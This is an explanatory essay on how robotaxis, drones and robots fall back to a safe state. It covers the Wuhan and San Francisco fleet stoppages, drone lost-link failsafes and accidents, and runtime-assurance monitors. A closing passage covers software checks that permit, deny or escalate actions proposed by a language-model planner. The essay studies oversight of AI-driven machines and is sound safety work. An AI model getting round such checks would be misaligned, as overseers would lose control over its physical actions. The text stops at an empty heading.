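China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April, something like a lockout on the whole industry, and Baidu had to suspend its service in Wuhan. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) notes that this was at least the second time a Baidu incident had led to a pause. Regulators finished a safety review of the industry in late June and then gradually resumed issuing permits. Residents have filmed Apollo Go cars back on Wuhan's streets since early July, some with safety drivers, but ifeng reported on 9 July that most were still under covers in car parks.

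The government also prepared a compulsory national safety standard that addresses the suspected cause. The draft, which was finished in June and submitted for approval, would require an automated car's onboard system to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance itself, rather than leave the problem to remote staff.

### Overloaded people and a failed link

In San Francisco, the cars and at least some of their connections were working, but there were too few people to answer the cars' requests. The failure built up over perhaps an hour, and most cars drove on once they got an answer or no longer needed one. In Wuhan, if the reports are right, the cars lost a system they all shared. They stopped at almost the same time, and extra remote staff wouldn't have helped if they couldn't reach the cars.

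A remedy for one failure may not help with the other. Telling the cars about a blackout reduces the load on people but requires a working connection. The Wuhan fleet needed a backup connection and, more importantly, cars that could leave the lane without any connection. The cars may well have been able to do this, since Lu's car eventually drove off the main carriageway and so wasn't physically stuck.

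Both failures contradict the assumption, easily made when calculating risk, that cars fail independently. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis is stuck for one minute in every 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one car is stuck at any moment, and the chance of 100 being stuck together is practically zero. But if all the cars depend on one server that fails once every three years, 100 or more will be stuck together about that often. Testing a single car for millions of miles might never reveal that the cars can fail together.

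When many cars stop at once, the average stop also becomes more dangerous. In the formula based on BSI's guidance, the risk of standing in the road is proportional to the waiting time. Suppose an operator has ten recovery crews that each take 20 minutes to clear a car. A single broken-down car waits 20 minutes. If 100 cars stop at once, the crews clear ten every 20 minutes, so the last cars wait 200 minutes and the average wait is 110. The average risk per car is then 5.5 times as high, not counting the extra delay from the traffic jam that slows the crews down.

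Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that the cars' "safe stop" didn't account for a failure on this scale, and this supports their view. A smaller case had already shown the problem in 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped together in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and blocked traffic.

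### Does a stop in a live lane count?

Engineers and lawyers disagree about whether a car that stops in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. The answer affects what a company promises when it calls its cars Level 4, because a Level 4 car must be able to reach that condition without human help.

The April 2021 edition of SAE's J3016, which sets out the levels of automation, defines the minimal risk condition much as BSI does, but allows the way a car achieves it to vary with the failure, the conditions the system was designed for and the situation on the road. The car may leave its lane or simply stop in its current path.

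Smith objects that this makes the definition circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach in the circumstances, every system that can stop will always reach it. A car that can only stop in its lane would then qualify as Level 4, and no system would be classed as Level 3.

In an essay for Stanford CIS, Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best that this particular system can manage now, given any faults or design limits of its own. The "expected" condition depends only on the rest of the vehicle and the road. Unless one of those prevents it, the expected condition is a stop outside the traffic lanes, and Smith wants SAE to add this as a minimum.

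If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, he says, no driver could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets the expectation. The same applies if a blizzard makes the road impassable. But if a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, he counts stopping in the lane as a system failure, even if that is the best the system can then do, because the car was otherwise able to reach the shoulder.

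The case for stopping in the lane mostly concerns the immediate decision, since pulling over can itself do harm, as it did in the Cruise crash. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on what should happen after a minimal risk manoeuvre, adds that a faulty car might swerve into a faster lane and end up in a more dangerous place. It also describes stopping in the lane as less dangerous in a city than on a motorway, because the difference in speed between the stopped car and other traffic is smaller. For motorways, it calls for a strong incentive to get the car moving again or onto the shoulder.

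These arguments are compatible with Smith's. He agrees that a car with failed sensors may have to stop in the lane, but he wouldn't let its maker count that as success. This seems right, since otherwise the maker would have less reason to fit backup sensors. The main weakness of his proposal, which he acknowledges, is that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. For example, brakes that both the software and a human driver can operate might count as part of either.

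The Wuhan cars probably did not meet this standard, because losing contact with Baidu is a limit of the driving system, not the road, and at least one of the cars could still drive.

The San Francisco stoppage is harder to classify. A car that waits at a junction for a confirmation hasn't ended its trip, so Waymo can argue that the rules on minimal risk conditions don't apply yet. In its filing, Waymo presents waiting as the cautious response to uncertainty. Waiting is reasonable for ten seconds but not for ten minutes. Smith thinks a system that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, is arguably only Level 3.

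Limiting how long a car waits for an answer would solve most of this problem. For example, after two minutes without one, the threshold California already uses to count stoppages, the car could end the trip and look for somewhere to pull over. A car at the front of a queue at a junction might have to cross the junction first, so it would still need to be able to do that without help.

### Germany's technical supervisor

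Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place, with hazard lights on and due regard to traffic. A vehicle that loses its radio link must enter that condition by itself.

Every vehicle must also have a "technical supervisor", a person with legal duties who can switch off its driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres the system proposes. Like a remote assistant in the US, the supervisor doesn't drive, and the vehicle must not carry out an instruction that would endanger people. When a vehicle goes to a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must immediately contact the passengers and take any steps needed for road safety. Lu's half-hour wait for a recorded message would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

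The law doesn't settle the dispute over stopping in a live lane, because the lane may be the safest place possible. It is also written for a single vehicle, although one supervisor can look after several. If a network failure stopped all of them at once, the supervisor would have to call every passenger immediately. If a whole fleet lost its connection, the rule on lost links would make all the vehicles pull over together, which is better than stopping in the lanes but could still fill the available places. Aircraft operators must also plan for a lost link, but for drones that plan can't be to pull over.

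### Ambulances and fire engines

During the San Francisco blackout, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

The city also struggled to reach Waymo. Its emergency management department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. The department's director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the hearing that the city had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders moved its cars themselves, but Carroll's account suggests there were more.

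The hotline delay was arguably worse than the delay at the junctions. When a car blocks a fire engine, the crew knows what needs to happen, and the company could act on that if it answered promptly. The hotline failed when crews most needed it because the surge that slowed the remote assistants slowed the hotline too.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 reports of such problems, mostly from San Francisco and Austin. In 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance until first responders steered the robotaxi away. During an earlier storm there, several robotaxis pulled over but still partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

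They argue that stopping reduces the risk of a crash but can shift work and danger to other people, so cars should learn to follow instructions from police and firefighters. In one test they cite, run in controlled conditions without smoke or bad weather, a system recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. Even at 97%, a fleet that met 7,000 such gestures in a day would misread about 210. The car also has to determine whether the person waving has the authority to direct it.

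The collection is a useful list of what can go wrong, but it can't show how often these failures happen. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that companies and cities report incidents inconsistently. One of the 11 incidents involved a delivery robot instead of a car. They also blame the harm in the Cruise crash on a sudden stop, but much of it came from the car moving again afterwards.

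Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, but as Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) points out, crash statistics don't include cars that delay an ambulance without hitting it.

### What regulators did next

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Vehicles had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency said these were not rare edge cases and that it would meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

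The letter created no new requirements. NHTSA was already working on performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Later in July, NHTSA said it would speed up the standards. A national strategy followed in September, but it also imposed no binding obligations. A bill in Congress would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and federal minimum standards, but it is unlikely to progress before the current Congress ends.

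California has moved faster. Since 1 July 2026, companies there must answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Each car needs a two-way voice device so that a firefighter beside it can talk to a person. Emergency services can also send a digital boundary, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. Such a boundary could have helped at the substation fire if the cars could still drive and the roads weren't already jammed.

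A second California law, SB 1246, mostly takes effect in July 2028. Conklin (2026), writing on behalf of the state's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, says that before this law, companies had no duty to send anyone to a car causing an obstruction. Under the new law, companies must immediately send a technician who can drive the car away or tow it. If a whole fleet fails, they must tell the local authorities where the cars are and what condition they are in.

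The law also addresses the queue by requiring a company to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. Much depends on how regulators interpret "maximum", which might mean a few dozen sessions on a normal day but could mean one for every car in the city during a blackout. Capacity for 800 connections would also be of little use if only 70 people were available to answer them.

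An early version of the bill would have required one remote worker for every three vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 workers on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo had. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars request help. This criticism is fair because a fleet that needs help once a day requires far fewer staff than one that needs it every hour. But regulators can only set a better requirement if companies disclose how often their cars request help, and all seven companies refused to give Markey this information. Legal 500's account of the final law doesn't mention a ratio.

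The law also introduces penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle, but only when a car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The penalty might have applied to the 40-minute ambulance delay, but it wouldn't cover a 25-minute delay, which could easily be fatal to a patient.

Texas relies more on the companies' own plans. A law passed in 2025 requires companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially. A company must state that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails, and give first responders a plan for contacting its staff and moving a vehicle off the road. The state can suspend or restrict a company whose vehicles endanger the public. Companies have more freedom than under California's time limits, but first responders in Texas have less assurance that somebody will answer them within 30 seconds.

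## A drone that loses its radio link

A flying drone uses up its battery or fuel to stay in the air, so it can't wait indefinitely, as a robotaxi can at the kerb. Its only lasting safe state is on the ground, in a place where landing hurts nobody. Until it gets there, it is in a safe-state transition with a time limit.

A multirotor, such as a quadcopter, lifts itself with several upward-facing propellers and can hover over one spot. Hovering drains the battery about as fast as flying does, and if the motors lose power, the drone falls. A fixed-wing drone gets its lift from air moving over its wings, so it has to keep flying forwards and can only circle to stay in one area. At 18 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 57 metres, so the drone needs a clear space more than 110 metres across. Unlike a multirotor, it can glide for some distance without power.

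Circling can work well if the link comes back. The UK's air accident investigator (AAIB, 2025) describes a fixed-wing Tekever AR5 that lost its link because its control unit lost power. Disconnecting a laptop had isolated the backup power supply, so it could run the equipment for only a limited time. The aircraft flew a holding pattern until the crew set up emergency communications and flew it back to base.

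### From lost signal to landing

Drone makers call the prepared response to a lost link a failsafe, although a drone isn't fail-safe in the sense of being safe when switched off. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, describes how it works. If the operator has chosen "return" as the response, the sequence is as follows:

1. The signal stops. The drone keeps flying on the last stick position it received until a timeout runs out, so the timeout has to be short.
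2. The drone holds, by hovering or circling, for a set delay. This gives the link time to recover and the pilot time to notice.
3. It climbs to its return altitude, to clear any obstacles on the way.
4. It flies to its home position, usually the take-off point.
5. A multirotor descends and lands. By default, a fixed-wing drone circles at a lower altitude instead, because it needs a clear landing path that somebody has planned beforehand.

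If the pilot's signal returns during the hold, the pilot has to switch flight mode to take over. Moving the sticks, which is easier to do by accident, isn't enough.

The safe return altitude depends on the surroundings, so a default can be dangerous. *rtl_params.c* (Oes), an older PX4 settings file, sets the default at 60 metres. *RTL Mode*, from the manual for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, gives a default minimum of 15 metres for multirotors. A drone that flies home at 15 metres could hit a house or a tree that its pilot had steered around on the way out.

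Operators can also set the drone to land where it is. This avoids the flight home, but the drone may be over a road, a lake or a roof. The AAIB's *Final Report UAV DJ Matrice M210, manoeuvring, Poole Dorset UK* (2022) describes a police drone that drifted out of sight, lost communication and hit a house while landing automatically.

### How waiting uses up the way home

Suppose a quadcopter is inspecting a power line 3 km from home, at a height of 40 metres, when it loses its link with 540 seconds (9 minutes) of battery left. It climbs to 60 metres at 2 metres per second, flies home at 10 metres per second and descends at 1 metre per second. The return takes

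20/2 + 3,000/10 + 60/1 = 370 seconds

If the operator wants a margin of 50 seconds, the drone has to start back with at least 420 seconds left.

| Time since the link dropped | Battery left | What the drone can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 120 s | 540 to 420 s | Return with the full margin |
| 120 to 170 s | 420 to 370 s | Return with less margin |
| 170 to 500 s | 370 to 40 s | Land where it is, or partway home |
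| After 500 s | Less than 40 s | Fall, or open a parachute |

With a 5-second timeout and a 25-second hold, the drone lands after 400 seconds with 140 seconds of battery left. If it holds for three minutes before starting back, the battery runs out when it is 10 metres above its landing spot, and it hits the ground at about 14 metres per second.

A headwind of 4 metres per second would cut the drone's ground speed to 6 metres per second and lengthen the return to 570 seconds. In that wind, the drone would already have been unable to get home before the link dropped.

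A fixed battery threshold doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a full battery lasts 25 minutes, and the drone returns at 15% and lands immediately at 7%. If it hovers until the battery reaches 15%, it has 225 seconds of battery left when it sets off. Two minutes later the battery reaches 7% and the drone lands where it is, 1.9 km short of home.

PX4 therefore offers a "distance-aware" return, which compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to get home. In the example, it would end the hold after 120 seconds. But the operator has to turn this function on, and it never triggers if the autopilot has no estimate of the remaining flight time. With some batteries, the autopilot has no estimate until somebody enters the battery's capacity, and until then it gives no warning that the drone should turn back.

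### Losing position or crossing a boundary

A drone can fly home only if it has a position estimate and a record of where home is. If a multirotor loses both its link and a good position estimate, PX4 tries to return, then to land, and finally to descend. A drone that descends from 60 metres at 1 metre per second without knowing its position could drift almost 500 metres in a wind of 8 metres per second. A fixed-wing drone first circles at a constant bank, in case its position estimate recovers, and then descends.

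In 2021, police in Oxfordshire launched a Parrot Anafi drone before it had acquired a satellite signal, so it had no record of its take-off point. The AAIB reported that the return function had no effect when the pilot later tried to activate it. The drone then lost its connection and drifted away. It landed automatically about 5 km away, where searchers found it undamaged the next day. Checking before take-off that the drone had recorded its home position would have shown that it could not return automatically.

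Operators can also set a geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers a failsafe when the drone crosses it. Because the drone is already outside when this happens, PX4's newest version adds an inner boundary with a milder response. A drone might hover at the inner boundary and cut its motors only if it still crosses the outer one. For a multirotor, the gap between the two must be at least the stopping distance, v² / 2a, which is 24 metres for a drone flying at 12 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared. Wind or position errors can increase the gap needed.

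### Ending the flight deliberately

As a last resort, the autopilot can terminate the flight. In PX4, this turns off all flight controllers and sets the motors and other outputs to preset values, which can also release a parachute. Because termination is dangerous, PX4 disables it by default for geofence breaches.

A 5 kg drone that falls from 60 metres hits the ground with about 2,900 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance. Under a parachute at 5 metres per second, it lands with about 60 joules. But the parachute needs enough height to open, and from 60 metres the drone would drift nearly 100 metres in a wind of 8 metres per second. Termination makes most sense when the drone would otherwise fly somewhere more dangerous, such as into the path of an airliner.

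In 2019, the remote pilot of an Alauda Airspeeder, a large demonstration drone, lost control and operated its kill switch. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the AAIB's finding that the switch had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into a holding area for flights arriving at Gatwick Airport. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses. The AAIB says even a small drone falling from a few metres could kill somebody. A kill switch needs its own route to the motors, separate from whatever has failed.

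### Runtime assurance

The distance-aware return follows the same logic as a more general method called runtime assurance. A monitor tracks a complicated controller that nobody has fully verified, and switches control to a simpler, trusted backup while the backup can still succeed. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers the use of runtime assurance in aircraft.

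*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up, which is much easier to analyse than everything a pilot might do.

Choosing when to switch is the difficult part. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no safety limit now, and as recoverable if the backup, starting from there, can also keep every later state safe. The inevitable collision states that Pek and Althoff's planner avoids can be admissible but are never recoverable.

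The monitor must also allow for what the main controller could do before the next check. Suppose a drone is flying towards a boundary at speed v. The main controller could accelerate it at up to a, the backup can brake at b, and the monitor checks every T seconds. The main controller may keep control only if the distance to the boundary is at least

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

The first two terms are the distance the drone could cover before the next check, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it could reach by then. At 10 metres per second, with a and b both 4 metres per second squared, braking alone takes 12.5 metres. If the monitor checks twice a second, it has to switch at 23.5 metres. If it checks ten times a second, it can switch as late as 14.5 metres, which prevents some needless switches.

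Simplex traditionally requires engineers to certify both the backup and the switching logic in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes. The backup also needs sensors and power that survive the fault, enough control over the motors to carry out its manoeuvre and, on a drone, enough battery.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the backup controller during operation instead of proving it safe in advance, so it can be a neural network or another controller that works well but is hard to verify. They prove that the architecture is safe, and in one of their case studies it prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally give unsafe commands. Like Pek and Althoff's BMW, the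 system can fall back on the last plan that passed its check. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves. Sun and colleagues trained their humanoid monitor on simulations to recognize recoverable states, which gives no such proof.

Some designs reduce needless switching by letting the two controllers share information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the backup passes limited information to the main controller to help it trigger fewer fallbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* extends this cooperation to perception, the software that detects what is around the vehicle.

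Switching back to the main controller needs a stricter test than switching away from it. If the drone in the example switched back as soon as it was 14.6 metres from the boundary, the main controller might immediately fly it towards the boundary again, and control could alternate several times a second. The designer could instead require the drone to be 30 metres away and no longer approaching.

The PX4 autopilot's hold delay keeps a brief dropout from sending the drone home. If PX4 starts a return based on battery level and distance home, it continues even if the battery estimate improves on the way. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a lost-link response that continues after the signal returns, until the pilot changes flight mode. This works like a controlled lockout, since the aircraft keeps flying but doesn't resume its task by itself. However, if the pilot moved the mode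 switch while the link was down, the aircraft enters the newly selected mode as soon as the signal returns, which could surprise a pilot who had been trying switches to regain control.

### When the failsafe causes the crash

On 18 January 2018, an Aeryon SkyRanger took off in Brixton, London, in winds above the manufacturer's limit and couldn't hold its position. The AAIB found that a position warning, combined with the drone's automatic attempt to return home and land, triggered a software error that made it land where it was instead of at its home position. On the way down it lost its radio link, probably because it had drifted over a five-storey building that blocked the signal, and it hit a tree. Aerossurance's *Software Bug and High Winds Down Drone* reports that it came down about 30 metres from the take-off point and broke into several pieces.

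Here the drone began the fallback before it lost its link. The two triggers probably rarely occurred together, so testing each one separately might never have revealed the error. The wind also made the return less reliable, since a drone that can't hold its position in a gale may not be able to fly home against it.

In the second accident, on 27 June 2023, a pilot was flying a Malloy T150 manually over a field near Lincoln when it crossed its geofence and changed to an automated failsafe mode. The pilot reduced the throttle and switched back to manual, then lost control, and the drone hit the ground. The AAIB found that the low throttle setting at the moment of the switch caused the loss of control. The operator has stopped using the manual mode.

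The geofence response may have worked as designed, but it left the pilot with a dangerous way to take over. A safer design might block the switch to manual control until the throttle is high enough to keep the drone in the air, or blend the two throttle settings over a second or so. Regulation 157 similarly requires a car to check the driver before it gives up control.

Accident reports can't show how often failsafes do more harm than good, because investigators rarely look into cases where a drone loses its link and flies home without trouble.

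### The rules for flying out of sight

In the United States, most commercial drones fly under Part 107, a set of rules that requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Part 107 has little detail on how to handle a lost link. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires the pilot to ensure that the drone will pose "no undue hazard" to people, other aircraft or property if the pilot loses control for any reason.

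In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules to make drone flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. The final version has been under federal review since 10 July, and the law requires the FAA to issue it by 7 December 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

Under the proposal, operators would have to ensure adequate communications coverage where they fly and have procedures for losing contact with a drone. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says they would also have to report losses of control or communication, as well as unplanned landings. These reports could eventually provide figures on such events that accident investigations can't.

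Drones would also have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. This is especially important after a drone loses its link, when nobody on the ground can steer it away. Aircraft that don't broadcast would be harder to avoid, and in some areas the proposal would require them to give way to the drone.

Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* reports that a package delivery permit would cover up to 100 drones. If 30 of them lost a shared network, as the Wuhan robotaxis may have, they might all return to one landing pad. If each drone occupied the pad for a minute, the last would have to hover for almost half an hour. Many drones can't stay up that long, so a fleet needs more landing places or different return plans for different drones.

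In the European Union, most drone flights beyond the pilot's sight fall into the "specific" category. The operator either gets an authorisation based on a risk assessment or declares that it will follow a standard scenario. The standard scenario for these flights requires the drone to stay over ground that the operator controls and within 1 km of the pilot, or 2 km if observers watch the airspace.

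A drone must warn its pilot when the radio link is deteriorating or has failed. It must also have a predictable way to recover the link or end the flight with less danger to others, and a way to terminate the flight that does not depend on the automatic flight controls. The Airspeeder's ineffective kill switch is a good argument for the last requirement.

For other flights, authorities commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It defines a contingency volume around the planned flight area, where a drone that has strayed should hold or return. A drone that leaves the contingency volume needs an emergency procedure, typically flight termination. PX4's two geofences follow this scheme.

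Neither Part 107 nor the EU rules specify how many seconds a drone should wait after losing its link, or whether it should then return or land, whereas Regulation 157 sets fixed times for cars. This flexibility seems right, because the best choice depends on the battery, the distance home and what is below. But it makes safety depend heavily on how well the operator has set up the failsafe.

### Landing for the pilots

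A drone that nobody can reach needs a complete fallback, like the one Garmin's emergency Autoland provides for an aircraft whose pilot can't fly it. A passenger can start Autoland with a button, or it can engage by itself. It chooses a runway, taking weather and fuel into account, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the cabin had rapidly lost pressure. The two pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, and it landed the aircraft.

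A single landing with two conscious pilots on board shows that the whole sequence can work outside tests, but it provides little evidence of how reliable the system is. The handover also differed from one caused by a lost link, because the pilots were still there to supervise the system.

The next day, the King Air flew to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*). Healthy people can generally manage without a pressurised cabin at that altitude.

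## A robot whose software refuses the next action

Some robots now use a language model to plan their actions. A carer might tell a robot to move a patient from the bed to a wheelchair, and the model breaks this into steps such as lifting, carrying and lowering. The model can propose an unsafe or unauthorised step, so developers put a separate check between the model and the motors. The check permits each step, denies it, or escalates it to a person.

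A denial leaves the robot without a next step, so, like a drone that has lost its link, it needs a prepared fallback.

### Why refusing is easier in software

Some of these checks were designed for software agents, which send emails, make payments or change computer systems. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes one with three outcomes: permit, deny and defer. Deferring suspends the action until, for example, a person approves it, so it is a form of escalation. Fatmi writes each decision as

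(S, A) → (S′, r)

where S is the state of the system, A is the proposed action, S′ is the state afterwards and r is the outcome. If the check denies or defers the action, S′ = S. A refused payment leaves the bank balance as it was, and the agent can usually wait a week for approval without harm.

If software refuses the next action of a robot arm carrying a pan of hot oil at 0.5 metres per second, the arm still has to slow down without spilling the oil, and then use power to hold the pan level until someone decides what to do with it. The software's decision time hardly matters. In Fatmi's prototype, 95% of decisions took less than about 10 milliseconds, in which time the arm would move 5 mm.

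Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that a denied action in software has "no physical residue", whereas a robot has joint positions, contact forces and people nearby.

Software can also get stuck partway through a task, for instance after taking money out of one account but before paying it into another. Databases deal with this by grouping the steps into a transaction. If the transaction can't finish, the database undoes all its changes. A robot that has lifted a patient can't undo the lift this way. It has to carry the patient back, which takes time and can itself go wrong.

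If Fatmi's check crashes or runs out of time, the answer defaults to "deny", which engineers call failing closed. This is a sensible default for payments, but it doesn't specify what a robot in mid-movement should do instead. Qin and colleagues chose the same default for their robot framework and acknowledge that it may cause failures in time-critical operations.

### Refused halfway through a lift

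Suppose a care robot lifts a patient 30 cm off a bed at 5 cm per second, carries her 1.2 metres sideways at 10 cm per second, and lowers her 40 cm into a wheelchair at 5 cm per second. The transfer takes 6 + 12 + 8 = 26 seconds. Halfway across, the wheelchair's brake goes out of the camera's view, and the software check blocks the next movement.

The robot can freeze in about 0.2 seconds, but that leaves the patient suspended in the air. A carer might need two minutes to arrive and another 30 seconds to understand the problem.

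| Response | Time until the patient is supported | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | No limit, unless something else happens | Motors or brakes that can hold her |
| Go back to the bed | 6 + 6 = 12 s | A clear bed |
| Finish at the wheelchair | 6 + 8 = 14 s | A wheelchair in place with its brake on |
| Freeze and wait for a carer | 150 s, plus 12 to 14 s to lower her | A carer who is free to come |

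If the robot freezes, the patient hangs still for 150 seconds, whereas going back moves her for 12 seconds. Going back is safer unless a minute of moving is more than 12.5 times as dangerous as a minute of hanging still. This comparison understates the risk of waiting, because it leaves out the movement needed to lower her once the carer arrives.

The best response also depends on why the check refused. If the camera has lost sight of the brake, the way forward is uncertain, but the robot crossed the space behind it six seconds ago, so it should probably go back. If the robot's permission has expired, nothing physical has changed, so finishing is as safe as it was a moment earlier. But if a sensor shows that a strap is slipping, any sideways movement could make things worse, and the robot may have to hold still until help comes. A check that returns only "deny" doesn't give the fallback enough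 information to choose between these responses.

The robot can call the carer as soon as the check blocks the next action, and act while it waits. If it then goes back to the bed, the patient will have been lying down for more than two minutes by the time the carer is ready to help.

### Two orders of fallback

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, also use the example of a transfer from bed to wheelchair. They argue that withdrawing a robot's authority in the middle of one may cause the very harm that the rules are meant to prevent. They therefore treat withdrawing authority and physically stopping as separate decisions, and propose a graduated transition:

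1. The robot loses its full authorisation and switches to a fallback mode with tighter limits.
2. It reduces its speed and autonomy to the minimum it needs to reach a safe intermediate state.
3. It completes the current action to that state, for example by returning the patient to a supported position.
4. It requests handover to a qualified person and reports its state and the reason for the transition.
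5. If nobody takes over within a set time, it makes a category 1 or category 2 stop.
6. If it breaches a hard safety limit, it may have to make a category 0 stop at once, whatever it is doing.

Most usefully, the robot puts the patient down in the third step before it hands over to a person in the fourth, so a slow answer does little harm. Whoever authorises the robot must specify in advance who is qualified to take over, how long the robot may wait for them, and what it does if nobody is available.

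The last step is harder to defend when the robot is holding a person. The hard limits include collisions, excessive force and a sudden departure from the approved conditions, such as a door opening into an area nobody has cleared. Cutting the power mid-lift because a door has opened would be a poor response, and dangerous if the brakes couldn't hold the patient. Excessive force might only mean that the patient has grabbed the bed rail, in which case the robot should yield. Eide and Holt say only that a breach of these limits "may" require a category 0 stop, so a designer could rule out that stop for lifts.

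ARC-2 is an untested proposal and gives no timings for its steps. These timings could change the design. For example, returning to the bed at half speed would take 24 seconds instead of 12, keeping the patient in the air longer. Eide and Holt invite people who run such robots to contribute timings. They also leave open whether withdrawing authority counts as a safety function. If it does, it would need the kind of reliability rating that a factory robot's protective stop has.

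*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, from August 2026, describes planning software that proposes 8 or 16 short movements at a time. A fixed set of physical rules, called a shield, rejects any that break the robot's limits. If the shield rejects them all, the robot responds in four stages: it stops, backs up to the last state in which it had a permitted movement, replans with more candidates and a shorter horizon, and finally requests remote control by a person.

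The robot is supposed to try the steps in order until one succeeds. But the design assumes that a safe stop is available in every operating state, so, read literally, it would never let the robot get past the first step. Presumably the robot is meant to stop and then continue to the next steps. When lifting a patient, it would stop for a moment and then go back to the bed, which is a good response if it can hold the patient.

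Stopping isn't safe for every robot. In the earlier simulations of a humanoid at a conveyor, stopping was unsafe from almost a third of the sampled states. Backing up also has limits, because a robot that has poured a drink can't undo that by reversing its movement. Calling a person only as a last resort wastes time if a carer needs two minutes to arrive.

As with the shuttles, developers should report how often a robot uses its fallbacks, here with a separate figure for each step of the ladder. Suppose two care robots each complete 1,000 lifts without an injury. One goes back to the bed 10 times and calls a carer once, while the other goes back 200 times and calls a carer 50 times. Injury records would not show that the second robot puts patients through many more interrupted lifts and takes up much more staff time. A rising rate can also be an early warning. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied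 Intelligence* lists repeated replanning and increasingly frequent interventions among the signs that safety margins may be shrinking, even if no single event counts as a failure.

In 600 simulated episodes of manipulation tasks, the full August 2026 system's completion rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of the shield alone, and the share of collisions that its predictions missed fell from 21% to 14%. These results are mostly about choosing better movements, so they are weak evidence of how well the ladder works when no movement is permitted.

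### Actions that are always permitted

If a check fails closed, it can also block the movements that would make the robot safe. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a check that compares each action with a signed mission, which lists what the robot may do and until when. The check rejects ordinary actions if the signature is invalid, the mission has expired, the information about the robot's state is out of date, or the checking software fails. Under that rule alone, a care robot whose mission expired at 14:30 would not be allowed to lower a patient it had lifted at 14:29.

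They therefore suggest authorising a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and requesting human help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions on when the robot may use each one.

The safe action depends on what the robot is doing. Releasing force is right if the arm is pinching somebody, but disastrous if it is holding up a patient. Returning to a marked position could mean carrying the suspended patient across the room. A care robot would probably need another action, such as lowering the patient onto the nearest support, which it could use only when its sensors confirm that there is something underneath.

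The list should stay short because the robot can take any action on it without the ordinary check. An action belongs on the list if doing nothing is usually worse and simple conditions can exclude the cases where the action would do harm.

Chepuri and Srivastava also warn that if the check crashes, the controller must not start carrying out the model's raw commands. They would make the check a mandatory part of the path to the motors. The emergency actions then need to run on something that keeps working after the crash, most likely the robot's local controller. This failure policy is a design, and they have not yet connected the system to a working robot or a robot simulator.

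### What the simulated trials measured

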